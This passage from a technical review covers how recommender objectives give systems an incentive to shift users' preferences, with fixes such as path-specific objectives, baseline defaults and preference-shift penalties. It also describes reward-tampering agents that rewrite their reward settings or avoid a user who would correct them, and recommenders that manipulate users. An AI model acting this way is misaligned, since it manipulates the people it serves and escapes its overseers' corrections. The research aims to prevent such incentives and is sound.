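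Clickbait shows the same weakness. It pleases users briefly and then makes them distrust the recommendations. If that distrust counts as part of $\theta$, an objective that ignores changes in $\theta$ leaves out the harm of causing it, along with any gains from changing users.

The path-specific objective can also produce a bad outcome for Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start. Left alone, he would lose interest by the next step. But Farquhar and colleagues score each action from the user's current preferences, so showing him a conspiracy post now earns 100. The post also keeps him interested until the next step, when another one earns 100 again. The recommender therefore keeps him interested indefinitely, even though it gets no credit for doing so.

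None of this contradicts what Farquhar and colleagues proved. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say a rule creates an "incentive for reward influence" whenever every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. This definition includes side effects, which Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to remove. The examples are better read as illustrations of an unstable delicate state.

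The last rule in the table is their own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable set of preferences rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

ParetoUD picks a policy that passes this test, such that no other passing policy is better for some $\theta$ and at least as good for all the rest. It permits influence only if no version of the person that could result would object. In the panda example, if doing nothing means showing cats, showing pandas fails because a cold user gets 0.66 clicks from them instead of 0.97, even though a warm user would get 5. Only showing five cats passes. For Bob, too, only doing nothing passes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that this will be common, and say that when it happens, people might ask whether to build the system at all.

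They conclude that designers have to choose between being very cautious and making contestable moral judgments. They don't think this is hopeless, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. It might also help to represent preferences about moving from one cognitive state to another, which their model can't do directly. In their model, Bob can object to conspiracy content but not to becoming someone who likes it.

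### Limits on size and speed

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to this argument in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing, and that a designer can't improve on that without saying how to evaluate preference change. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, so they see the task as governing it. They propose letting a system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints.

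One of them limits how far and how fast a system may shift preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance. The sum of $\Delta_\theta$ over time must stay within a budget $B$, and no single value may exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$. These limits resemble the region of "safe shifts" that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2022, except that Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational system, the baseline could be what a human tutor would have done.

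A limit like this works for Kanwal and Tran's own example, a feed of short, exciting clips that gradually wears down people's patience for anything longer. It works less well when the size of a change is a poor guide to its value. Giving up smoking may be an enormous change for the better, and a small nudge may be enough to tip an election. The formula also compares averages, so if a system is equally likely to push a user to the left or to the right, the expected position doesn't change and the measured influence is zero.

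A budget also leaves the incentive to change preferences in place. Suppose a user's opinion of pandas is scored 0 if cold and 1 if warm, and the baseline is to show cats. Showing five pandas instead raises the expected opinion by 0.4 at each post from the second to the fifth, for a total of 1.6. With a budget of 0.8, the recommender could show pandas to a random half of its users and keep half of the extra clicks. A recommender whose objective rewards changing people will use its whole budget and favor changes that the distance measure underrates. The path-specific objective removes this incentive but doesn't limit how much people change.

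Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints requires that the person not regret what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. On its own, this is circular in the same way as Alice's approval. They pair it with a rule that a system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape preferences. That rule would probably protect Bob from conspiracy theories. It would also prohibit the true stories about plane crashes if they left the listener with an exaggerated idea of the risk. It doesn't cover coming to like pandas, because that involves no factual error.

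Two further constraints require the system not to set people's short-term wants against their long-term values, and to keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran offer all this as a sketch, without experiments. They don't specify the distance measure, the budgets or the baseline, and they say that each involves a moral commitment. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where the existing course is harmful. They make some progress by dividing the choice that Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe into smaller ones that people can see and argue about, but those choices still have to be made.

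### Where the law draws the line

The European Union has drawn a legal line in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the distortion must also lead people to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, distinguish the banned techniques from lawful persuasion, which is done openly and respects people's autonomy.

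The article thus includes tests of both the route and the outcome, and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The words "or the effect" matter for recommenders because an operator whose system distorts people's decisions can't defend itself simply by saying that nobody intended this. Before the Act was adopted, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed definitions of intent and covertness for the Act's manipulation rules, partly to distinguish systematic manipulation from manipulation by chance.

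Other areas of law vary in whether they require intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't formally require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence. They also note that courts often ask how a reasonable person would have reacted, which makes little sense when a company aims a personalised advertisement at one person at a particular time of day.

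The EU ban covers much less than the path-specific objective does. It protects decisions, so it would almost certainly not cover a slow drift in someone's taste in music that can't be tied to a particular decision and causes no serious harm. But the ban can also apply where the recommender has no incentive to change anyone's preferences, because a side effect can distort a decision. So an operator can't show that a recommender is lawful by showing that it has no instrumental control incentive.

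### Which criteria can become paths

A path-specific objective can use a criterion only if the criterion depends on the route by which a preference changes, as the distinction between reasons and other influences does. A designer who approved of changes through learning could restore the arrow from what users know to what they like, one of those that the objective removes. The recommender would then get credit for tastes that people acquire by learning something, but not for those they acquire through habit or mood. It would also regain an incentive to change tastes, since a path would run from posts through knowledge and preferences to clicks, and it would choose facts that shift tastes in ways that lead to more clicks. The designer would still have to separate the effect of knowledge from that of other influences, which isn't possible from data in which they always change together, as in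 Armstrong and Gorman's mace game.

A designer can also draw a different diagram for each user, with paths that reflect how that user wants their preferences to change. If the cook says that she wants to learn to like mushrooms, the designer can stop protecting that one taste in her case. This helps if she would end up clicking 90 percent of mushroom recipes. If she would click only half of them, the recommender still shows pasta, because removing the protection rewards only changes that increase clicks. The designer would do better to reward the change itself. Three mushroom recipes followed by seven pasta recipes bring 4.8 clicks, compared with 6.0 for pasta alone, so any bonus above 1.2 clicks for teaching her would be enough. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for cases where nobody can say which preferences are better, but here the user has said which she wants.

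Most of the other criteria (harm, later approval, limits on size and speed, and unambiguous desirability) apply to outcomes, whatever causal path produced them. A designer can use them as constraints on the policy or as tests after training, but can't express them as a list of arrows in a causal diagram. Covertness is also hard to represent in a diagram, because the same arrow from a post to a taste can be open for a user who understands the feed and covert for one who doesn't. Intent concerns how the system arrives at its policy.

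The two kinds of criteria can work together. Removing the causal paths through preference change takes away the recommender's incentive to cause it, and a limit on outcomes catches some of the changes that happen anyway.

### Excluding every preference change

Each criterion does badly on some case, so a designer might give the recommender no credit for any change in preferences, welcome or not. This rule is weaker than treating all influence as manipulation, which would make the maths program count as manipulative.

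The main argument for the rule is that wrongly permitting a path is worse than wrongly excluding one. If the designer wrongly excludes a path, the recommender misses some chances to help, but users can still turn to teachers, critics and friends. If the designer wrongly permits one, training will search for whatever preference changes along that path best serve the objective, and the recommender will produce them in every user who responds. The rule also suits a company whose interests conflict with its users' wishes, because it leaves the company fewer judgments to make about which changes are good for users.

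In a survey described in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about which way it ran. Only a minority objected, and the question was about AI in general rather than feeds, but the disagreement about bias is a reason not to let a platform choose how users' preferences change.

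The rule limits a recommender's incentives but doesn't guard against bad results. Under it, a recommender would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories and would have no reason to help an addict stop. The argument from unequal mistakes also weakens as people rely more on one system for most of what they read and hear, because there may then be no teacher or critic to do what the recommender doesn't.

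The rule still seems a sensible starting point for a general-purpose feed, with exceptions for changes that users have asked for. It makes no sense for a maths app, because the pupils signed up to be changed and the designers can include the pupils' learning directly in the reward.

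## Choosing the default against which actions are scored

An objective that ignores preference change still needs a value for the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose it. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the user's preferences when the recommender makes a decision, $s_t$ is the rest of the state at that moment, and $\bar z$ is the value that the objective uses for the user's preferences $n$ steps later.

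| Default | Assumed preferences | What the designer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | A policy $\bar\pi$ worth trusting, and a simulator of how users respond to it | The policy shapes tastes too, or the simulator is wrong |
| Drift rule | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | Knowledge of how tastes usually develop | The rule doesn't fit the user |
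| Fixed preferences | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of present preferences | Tastes change for outside reasons |

If the designer replaces the default $\bar\pi$ with what the recommender actually does, including the action being scored, the objective becomes the ordinary one, and the recommender again has an incentive to change users' preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues consider a trusted policy the most principled default. The designer picks a policy, such as recommending at random, and simulates what would happen if it made every recommendation from now on. The policy picks an item, the user reacts, the user's tastes shift a little, and the policy picks again. After $n$ rounds, the simulation gives a distribution over preferences, from which $\bar z$ is drawn for use in the objective. The simulator therefore has to predict accurately how the user's preferences would change under recommendations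 the user isn't actually getting.

A drift rule describes how preferences develop without modelling the feed. For instance, it might halve a user's interest in a sport in the month after the season ends. Any default policy implies such a rule, so a designer who knows how preferences develop doesn't need to simulate the recommendations. But a rule fitted to users' histories will include the influence of whatever recommender those users had.

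Fixed preferences need the least information. Farquhar and colleagues suggest them for cases where the designer can record the preferences and expects little change.

In the simulated recommender, the trusted policy picked articles at random, the drift rule made each user's favourite type of article slightly more appealing at every step, and the fixed default kept each user's initial preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the trusted policy slowed it slightly more than the others.

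### A football fan after the season

In a real feed, the choice of default can decide which item the recommender picks. Suppose it must choose between a five-part football series and a five-part cooking series, showing one part a day. The football season has just ended. Today the user would click a football post with probability 0.6 and a cooking post with probability 0.5. With a random feed, she would lose interest in football, and her probability of clicking a football post would fall by 0.1 a day. The football series would keep it at 0.6. Her interest in cooking stays the same in every case.

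| | Football series | Cooking series | Recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | Football |
| Preferences fixed today | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | Football |
| Trusted policy (random feed) | 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | Cooking |

When her preferences are held fixed, the football series gets the same score as under the ordinary objective, because the series would keep her a fan and the fixed-preference objective scores every option as if she stays one. The recommender therefore has no incentive to keep her a fan, but it still picks the series, which has that effect.

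If a drift rule lowers the probability by $r$ a day, the football series scores $3.0 - 10r$, so football wins when $r$ is below 0.05 and cooking wins when it is above. A small error in the rule can therefore reverse the choice. Changing the trusted policy can also reverse it. If the designer trusts a feed that shows plenty of football all year and keeps the user's interest in football at 0.6, football wins again.

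### What the default may not depend on

Two constraints apply to every default: the assumed preferences may depend neither on the action under evaluation nor on the policy in training.

A designer can easily break the first constraint by accident. Suppose a drift rule makes a user's interest in football fade faster when she stops opening the app. The designer is allowed to use her visits up to now, since the recommender's next action can't change them. But if the simulation applies the rule day by day using the visits that the football series brings, her assumed interest will fade more slowly, and the recommender will get credit for preserving her taste.

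It isn't enough for the assumed preferences to be independent of the action on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rewards so that it earns one if its side loses. Whatever it does, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *unriggable* because no action changes the expected reward function. The agent still reverses the rewards, because it is easier to lose on purpose than to win.

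A recommender could exploit a default in the same way. Suppose half of all users are always panda fans under the assumed preferences, but the recommender's posts determine which half. The recommender would gain by choosing the users who spend the most time on the site.

To see why the second constraint matters, suppose users tire of whatever they see most and the designer uses the current policy as the default. While the recommender shows cats, users are tired of cats under the default, so pandas score higher. Once it switches to pandas, cats score higher for the same reason. Training could alternate between the two indefinitely. Farquhar and colleagues note that one existing training method, decoupled approval, uses the current policy as its default.

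### Earlier proposals with fixed preferences

The redesign by Everitt and colleagues uses fixed preferences, rewarding the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's original preferences. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version and suggests keeping the effects of earlier posts out of the model by either using a model that assumes posts don't affect one another or showing each user only one post while collecting the data.

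Assuming independence is not enough, because a model trained on users who saw five panda posts in a row would still count clicks from people whose interest in pandas came from the first post. Showing each user only one post avoids this, but one response reveals little about that user's tastes.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* applies the same idea to the program that computes an agent's reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on agents that can rewrite their own code. Let $\Theta_t$ be the program's settings at time $t$ and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ the reward it computes for the state $S_t$. At time $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums, and an agent with the modified objective maximises the second:

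$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The modified agent scores every future state using the current settings, so it gains nothing by changing them to ones that would give higher scores. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the settings are the delicate state and the default is $\bar z = z_t$.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes the settings so both rocks and diamonds earn rewards, then collects both.

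The behavior of an agent with the modified objective depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it expects those choices to follow its later settings, it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current settings will govern its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. The user then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds as the designer intended.

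The same choice arises for a recommender that holds preferences fixed at each decision. If today's score depends on how tomorrow's recommender will respond to tomorrow's tastes, today's recommender has an incentive to keep the user a football fan so that tomorrow's will keep showing her football. The objective of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this because its simulation also gives the later recommender the assumed preferences.

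The result of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues requires that the settings directly affect only the reward. This is plausible for a computer program but not for a person. A person's tastes also affect which accounts she follows and how often she visits, so holding them fixed in the reward alone would not be enough.

### Earlier proposals with a trusted policy

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe agents with a *counterfactual reward*. Such an agent maximises the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a safe policy from the start. In the grid world, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have corrected the settings, so an agent that can infer this collects diamonds.

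A drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. Suppose a user complains that her feed is all politics. She wouldn't have made that complaint about a random feed, so a recommender that uses the random feed as its default could ignore it.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the general idea with three instructions to an agent:

- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
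- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.
- Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if nobody had turned you on.

Under the second instruction, the agent can put any message it likes in the envelope. It can't do this under the first, because the message already exists, or under the third, because nothing it writes affects what would have been there without it. The first instruction corresponds to fixed preferences, the second to the ordinary objective and the third to a trusted policy.

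Armstrong and colleagues call a way of learning rewards *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. They show how to convert any learning process $\rho$ into an uninfluenceable one by choosing a default policy $\pi$:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

Here $\mu$ is the environment, $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\eta_\pi$ is the new process. The formula computes the probability of a reward function $R$ by averaging the probability that the original process would assign to $R$ over every history that could occur under the default policy. The agent's own policy doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't influence the result.

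This was tested in another small grid world, where an agent asks a parent whether it should become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. Each step subtracts 0.1 points. The father is one square away and the mother two. The default policy is to walk to the mother, which makes her answer the correct one. In one test, each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other. An ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 points but gets 2.45 when the mother's answer determines the reward. An agent using the uninfluenceable process asks the mother and gets 5.0.

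The mother's answer is correct here only because of the default policy. If that policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. By the same arithmetic, an agent that asked him would have got the full 5.2 points, and one that asked the mother would have got 2.25. The experiment shows that the method makes an agent follow the default, but it can't test whether the default is a good one.

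### No feed is neutral

A designer may not be able to find a default that leaves users' tastes unchanged, because every feed has to show something. Even a random feed reflects the catalogue. If 70 percent of a site's videos are about football, about 70 percent of its random recommendations will be too, and people may come to like what they see most.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and an algorithm may have helped to choose those accounts. This seems to have happened in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. A chronological default that starts today would therefore include some of the algorithm's past influence. A default of no feed has a different problem, because many people would spend the time on another site's recommendations instead.

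Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, although their definition of influence depends on it. They recommend being especially cautious about influence in settings where it is hardest to define. This advice may help a company decide whether to deploy a recommender, but it doesn't help a designer choose a default.

Any default removes the incentive if it is independent of the action, even if it isn't neutral. But the choice of default affects which tastes the recommender gets credit for serving. In the panda example, cats score highest when the default is five cats. If the default is five pandas, 40 percent of users come to like pandas under the default too, so five pandas get credit for all 2.0 clicks and score highest.

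Farquhar and colleagues ask for a trustworthy policy as the default but don't discuss how a company might abuse the freedom to choose it. A company could use a frozen copy of its current click-maximising feed. The copy depends neither on the action nor on the policy in training, so it meets both constraints. The new recommender would have no incentive to change anyone's tastes, but it would get credit for serving the tastes that the old feed would have produced, and serving them would produce them again.

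This makes the choice of default partly a judgment about which influences on people's tastes are acceptable. A designer could rely less on that judgment by scoring the same items under several plausible defaults, such as a random feed, a chronological feed and one chosen by human editors. The choice matters little if the same item scores highest under all of them, but if the top item changes, as in the football example, somebody has to choose which default to use.

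### When fixed preferences go stale

A designer who fixes preferences has to decide when to record them. Preferences recorded when a user joined won't reflect how her life has changed since. She might have joined as a student and now have two children and no interest in nightclubs.

The recommender may even try to undo such changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues return to the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system records his preferences while he believes in conspiracies and always scores its actions by those preferences. If Bob later loses interest by chance, the best policy under this objective is to show him more conspiracy content to convert him back, because the objective gives no weight to his current wish to be left alone.

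Periodic updates don't necessarily solve this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences the system has locked in may express the same preferences again. If the designer asks Bob what he wants while he still believes in conspiracies, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

Farquhar and colleagues' formula, $\bar z = z_t$, instead uses the user's current preferences as the default at each decision. This default reflects outside changes that have already happened, but it treats tastes as fixed over the period that the score covers. That is usually reasonable for a twenty-minute session but not for a year, in which people may change jobs, move house or fall in love.

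### Small shifts that add up

A default that is reset at every decision also includes the recommender's earlier effects on the user. Farquhar and colleagues don't examine what happens when many small side effects accumulate.

Suppose a news feed has mild, sharp and extreme posts, and the recommender scores each post by how likely the user is to click it. At first, she clicks them with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20. Every mild post she sees raises her probability of clicking a sharp one by 0.01, and every sharp post raises her probability of clicking an extreme one by 0.01. Nothing else changes her tastes.

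| | Mild | Sharp | Extreme | Recommender shows next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Mild |
| After 6 mild posts | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.20 | Sharp |
| After another 32 sharp posts | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | Extreme |

The recommender is never rewarded for changing the user's tastes. It always picks the post that best suits her current tastes, but the thirty-ninth post is extreme. If the designer had kept her original preferences as the default, the recommender would have shown mild posts throughout.

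A trusted policy doesn't prevent this if its simulation starts from the user's present tastes, as it does in Farquhar and colleagues' formula. By the time the extreme post scores highest, the user already likes extreme posts, so a simulated random feed would start from that taste too.

The designer could instead start the simulation when the user joined and never reset it, as the counterfactual reward does. This would keep the recommender's past influence out of the default. But the simulated user would gradually diverge from the real one, and the recommender would choose posts to suit the simulated user. Farquhar and colleagues blame a similar divergence for the poor results over many steps of context swapping, a related training method.

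Resetting the default every few months would slow the progression towards extreme posts but not stop it, because side effects would still build up between resets and become part of the next default. Ideally, the default would include only changes that the feed didn't cause, such as the arrival of a new baby. To do that, the designer would have to know which changes the feed had caused.

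## Estimating how preferences would have developed under the default

Every default requires an estimate of how a particular user's preferences would have developed under it. Researchers usually answer "what if" questions by randomly assigning people to one treatment or another and comparing the averages, which works for total effects. But the path-specific objective requires estimating how many clicks a post would get from a user whose preferences had developed as if the recommender had shown something else. Neither group contains such users.

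### Two worlds with the same experiments

Suppose a recommender can show a quiz today or, by default, a cat post. Half of its users come back tomorrow, whichever it shows. Those who come back see pandas in their feed and come to like them. They also switch on notifications, which bring them to the site again the day after tomorrow. That day, a user clicks once if they are on the site and like pandas. The designer is happy for the recommender to gain clicks through the notifications, but wants to exclude gains through the change in preferences.

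To score the quiz, the designer has to combine the visits that would follow the quiz with the tastes that would have followed the cat post. The result depends on whether the same people return in both cases.

| | The same users return after either post | The quiz brings back exactly the users whom the cat post would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks after the quiz | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average clicks after the cat post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
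| Path-specific score of the quiz | 0.5 | 0 |

The score in the last column is 0 because everyone who returns after the quiz would have stayed away after the cat post, and so would never have come to like pandas. The cat post scores 0.5 in both worlds. If the quiz also brings 0.2 extra clicks today, the recommender should show the quiz in the first world and the cat post in the second. The designer cannot find out by experiment which world this is, because no user can go through the same day once with the quiz and once with the cat post.

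### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this problem arises. Suppose an analyst blocks some arrows in a diagram and wants the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along the paths that remain. If the chance terms are independent of one another, experiments fail to determine the effect exactly when some variable $W$ has all of the following:

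- an unblocked path from $X$ to $W$
- an unblocked path from $W$ to $Y$
- a blocked path from $W$ to $Y$

The effect then depends on two values of $W$ for the same person, the value under the new action for the unblocked path and the value under the reference action for the blocked path. Experiments show how often $W$ takes each value under each action, but not which pairs of values occur in the same person. Researchers call $W$ a *recanting witness*, after a witness who gives one story and then takes it back.

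Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival. An analyst might want to know AZT's effect on survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. No set of experiments can measure this effect, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. In the diagram, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so experiments can measure AZT's effect on survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT.

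In the diagram of repeated recommendations, the witness is the robust state one step later, $S_1$. Today's action affects $S_1$, and $S_1$ affects later rewards along permitted paths. It also affects them through the next preferences, $Z_2$, and the path-specific objective blocks that route. In the quiz example, $S_1$ is whether the user comes back tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues identify $S_1$ as the witness and accept that experiments can't determine their objective beyond a single time step. (Their restatement of the criterion contains a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, so anyone applying it should go back to the 2005 paper.)

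A recanting witness doesn't always cause a problem. In the cats and pandas example, the first click is a recanting witness because it affects later clicks both directly and through the user's opinion. But after five cats every user is cold towards pandas, so it doesn't matter how one person's two possible first clicks are related. Fixed preferences likewise avoid the problem, because the assumed preferences are the same whatever the user does next.

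Even the favourable cases are harder in practice than they sound, because Avin and colleagues allow the experimenter to set any variable in the diagram. A platform can randomise its posts, but it can't assign someone an opinion of pandas.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

The designer could assume that the quiz never drives away anyone who would have returned after the cat post. Since half of users return after the quiz and half return after the cat post, they must be the same half, and the quiz scores 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues mention a different assumption, counterfactual independence. Here it would mean that whether a user would return after the quiz is statistically independent of whether they would return after the cat post. A quarter of users would then return in both cases, so the quiz would score 0.25. A designer who accepts neither assumption can still report that the score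 lies between 0 and 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues note that such bounds are sometimes available.

A simulator always gives a single answer because its programmer decides how chance enters. It can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once with each post, and record both responses. But the answer then comes from the program, not from any data. Two programmers could write simulators that match every experiment a platform has ever run and still get different answers, 0.5 and 0, for the same quiz.

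### Drawing preferences from similar users

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed in 2014 to ask a slightly different question, which experiments can answer more often. Pearl's natural effects give each person the value that they themselves would have had under the reference action. An *interventional effect*, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, only matches the distribution of those values among people with the same characteristics beforehand. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* gives the formula for the direct effect, which in the notation used here is

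$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{a,\,G(\bar a\mid X)}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\bar a,\,G(\bar a\mid X)}\big].$$

$G(\bar a\mid X)$ is a random draw from the values that people with characteristics $X$ would have under the default $\bar a$. For a feed, it is a draw from the preferences that users with the same history would develop.

In the quiz example, half of all users would like pandas under the default, so the designer assigns each user a liking for pandas with probability 0.5. Half of users return after the quiz, and half of those like pandas, which gives an average of 0.25 clicks per user in both worlds. The designer no longer needs to know which users would have returned after each recommendation.

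The cat post now scores 0.25 as well, although it actually brings 0.5 clicks, because the coin toss has broken the link between coming back and liking pandas. Course notes from the University of Washington make the general point that interventional direct and indirect effects don't add up to the ordinary average effect. This matters a good deal to a medical researcher who wants to divide up an observed effect and less to a designer who only needs to rank posts, though the ranking can change too. The quiz, with its 0.2 extra clicks today, beats the cat post in both worlds, whereas under the original objective it loses in the second.

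Farquhar and colleagues' practical methods already look much like this. Their trusted policy and drift rule draw the assumed preferences from a distribution that depends on the user's current state, without trying to match the chance events affecting that user in two different worlds. The draw has to use everything known about the user, or the recommender will be unable to tailor posts.

Interventional effects don't help with unmeasured causes. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* (2026) uses them on Korean household data that don't record how severe people's illnesses were, and states that this choice keeps the quantity well defined but doesn't adjust for the missing severity. A feed's data have many such gaps. For instance, a new job may change both what someone likes and how often they have time to click, and the platform won't have a record of it.

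### Inferring preferences from choices

So far we have assumed that the designer knows users' preferences, but a real log records only what the feed showed and what people picked. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on induced preference shifts shows how to estimate users' preferences from such a log.

In their model, the user sees a slate (a list of items) and picks one. They assume that they know the *choice model*, meaning how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item:

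$$P(x\mid s,u)\;\propto\; P(s=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u}.$$

$P(s=x)$ is the share of the slate that consists of items like $x$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they like. A neural network reads the user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. Combining this with the choice model and the next slate gives a prediction of the next choice:

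$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t+1},x_{0:t})=\sum_{u_{t+1}}P(x_{t+1}\mid u_{t+1},s_{t+1})\,P(u_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},x_{0:t}).$$

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices users made. The training data doesn't include users' true preferences, so the network learns whatever preferences would explain those choices, given the choice model.

The estimated preferences therefore depend heavily on the choice model. Suppose a user who sees equal numbers of pandas and cats picks pandas 73 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, the formula implies that she values a panda 1 point more than a cat. With $\beta=2$, it implies that she values a panda only half a point more but picks more consistently. If that percentage later rises, she may have grown fonder of pandas or just started picking more consistently, and we can't tell which from these clicks alone.

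Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. They acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can predict the same choices, although the network recovered good beliefs in their experiments. Using a moderately wrong choice model did little damage, but the damage was larger when the model was more wrong. Wrong models also predicted new choices less accurately, which would give a designer some warning of the error.

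### Predicting preferences under another feed

The trained network can forecast how a user would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed:

1. The network reads the user's history and estimates their next preferences.
2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the estimated preferences and the choice model.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and starts again.

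Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of preferences at each future step. If step 2 uses a random recommender, this is the forecast required for a trusted-policy default.

An ordinary forecast of a user's preferences starts from the user as the old feed left them. Carroll and colleagues instead train one network to estimate users' initial preferences from their later behaviour, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different feed. A designer needs such estimates to keep the old feed's influence out of the default. They were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. One likely reason is that the method estimates only initial preferences, while a user's later preferences may also depend on their beliefs and moods.

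### Penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues use these forecasts to penalise a recommender for shifting preferences. They compare how engaging the chosen items are to the user the recommender has produced with how engaging the same items would have been to a user who had changed in some "safe" way:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

They use two versions of the safe preferences: those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a random feed. Subtracting both penalties from long-term engagement leads, after rescaling, to the objective

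$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_t(u_t^{\pi})+\nu_1\,e_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,e_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

Here $e_t(u)$ is the engagement value of the chosen item for a user with preferences $u$. The objective's three terms use the user's actual preferences, the initial preferences and the random-feed preferences, in that order, to evaluate the same item. The designer chooses the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and the experiments set both to 1. The first term still rewards the recommender for changing preferences, so the objective counteracts this incentive but doesn't remove it.

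### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users in the experiments because they needed to know users' true preferences to check the estimates, and no real log contains those preferences.

They represent tastes and items as directions on a circle, and the closer an item is to a user's taste, the more it engages the user. Most users start near 130 degrees and tend to move towards tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy. Users near 270 degrees choose most consistently, so a recommender can get the most engagement from them. The same effect occurs near 80 degrees, but it is weaker. With a random feed, users mostly drift towards 80. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drives them to 270 instead, and one trained only for the next choice does so less strongly.

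The table gives total engagement per simulated user. The first four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The last trained only on the network's imitation of them, as a real company's recommender might have to.

| Recommender | Judged by actual preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
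| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
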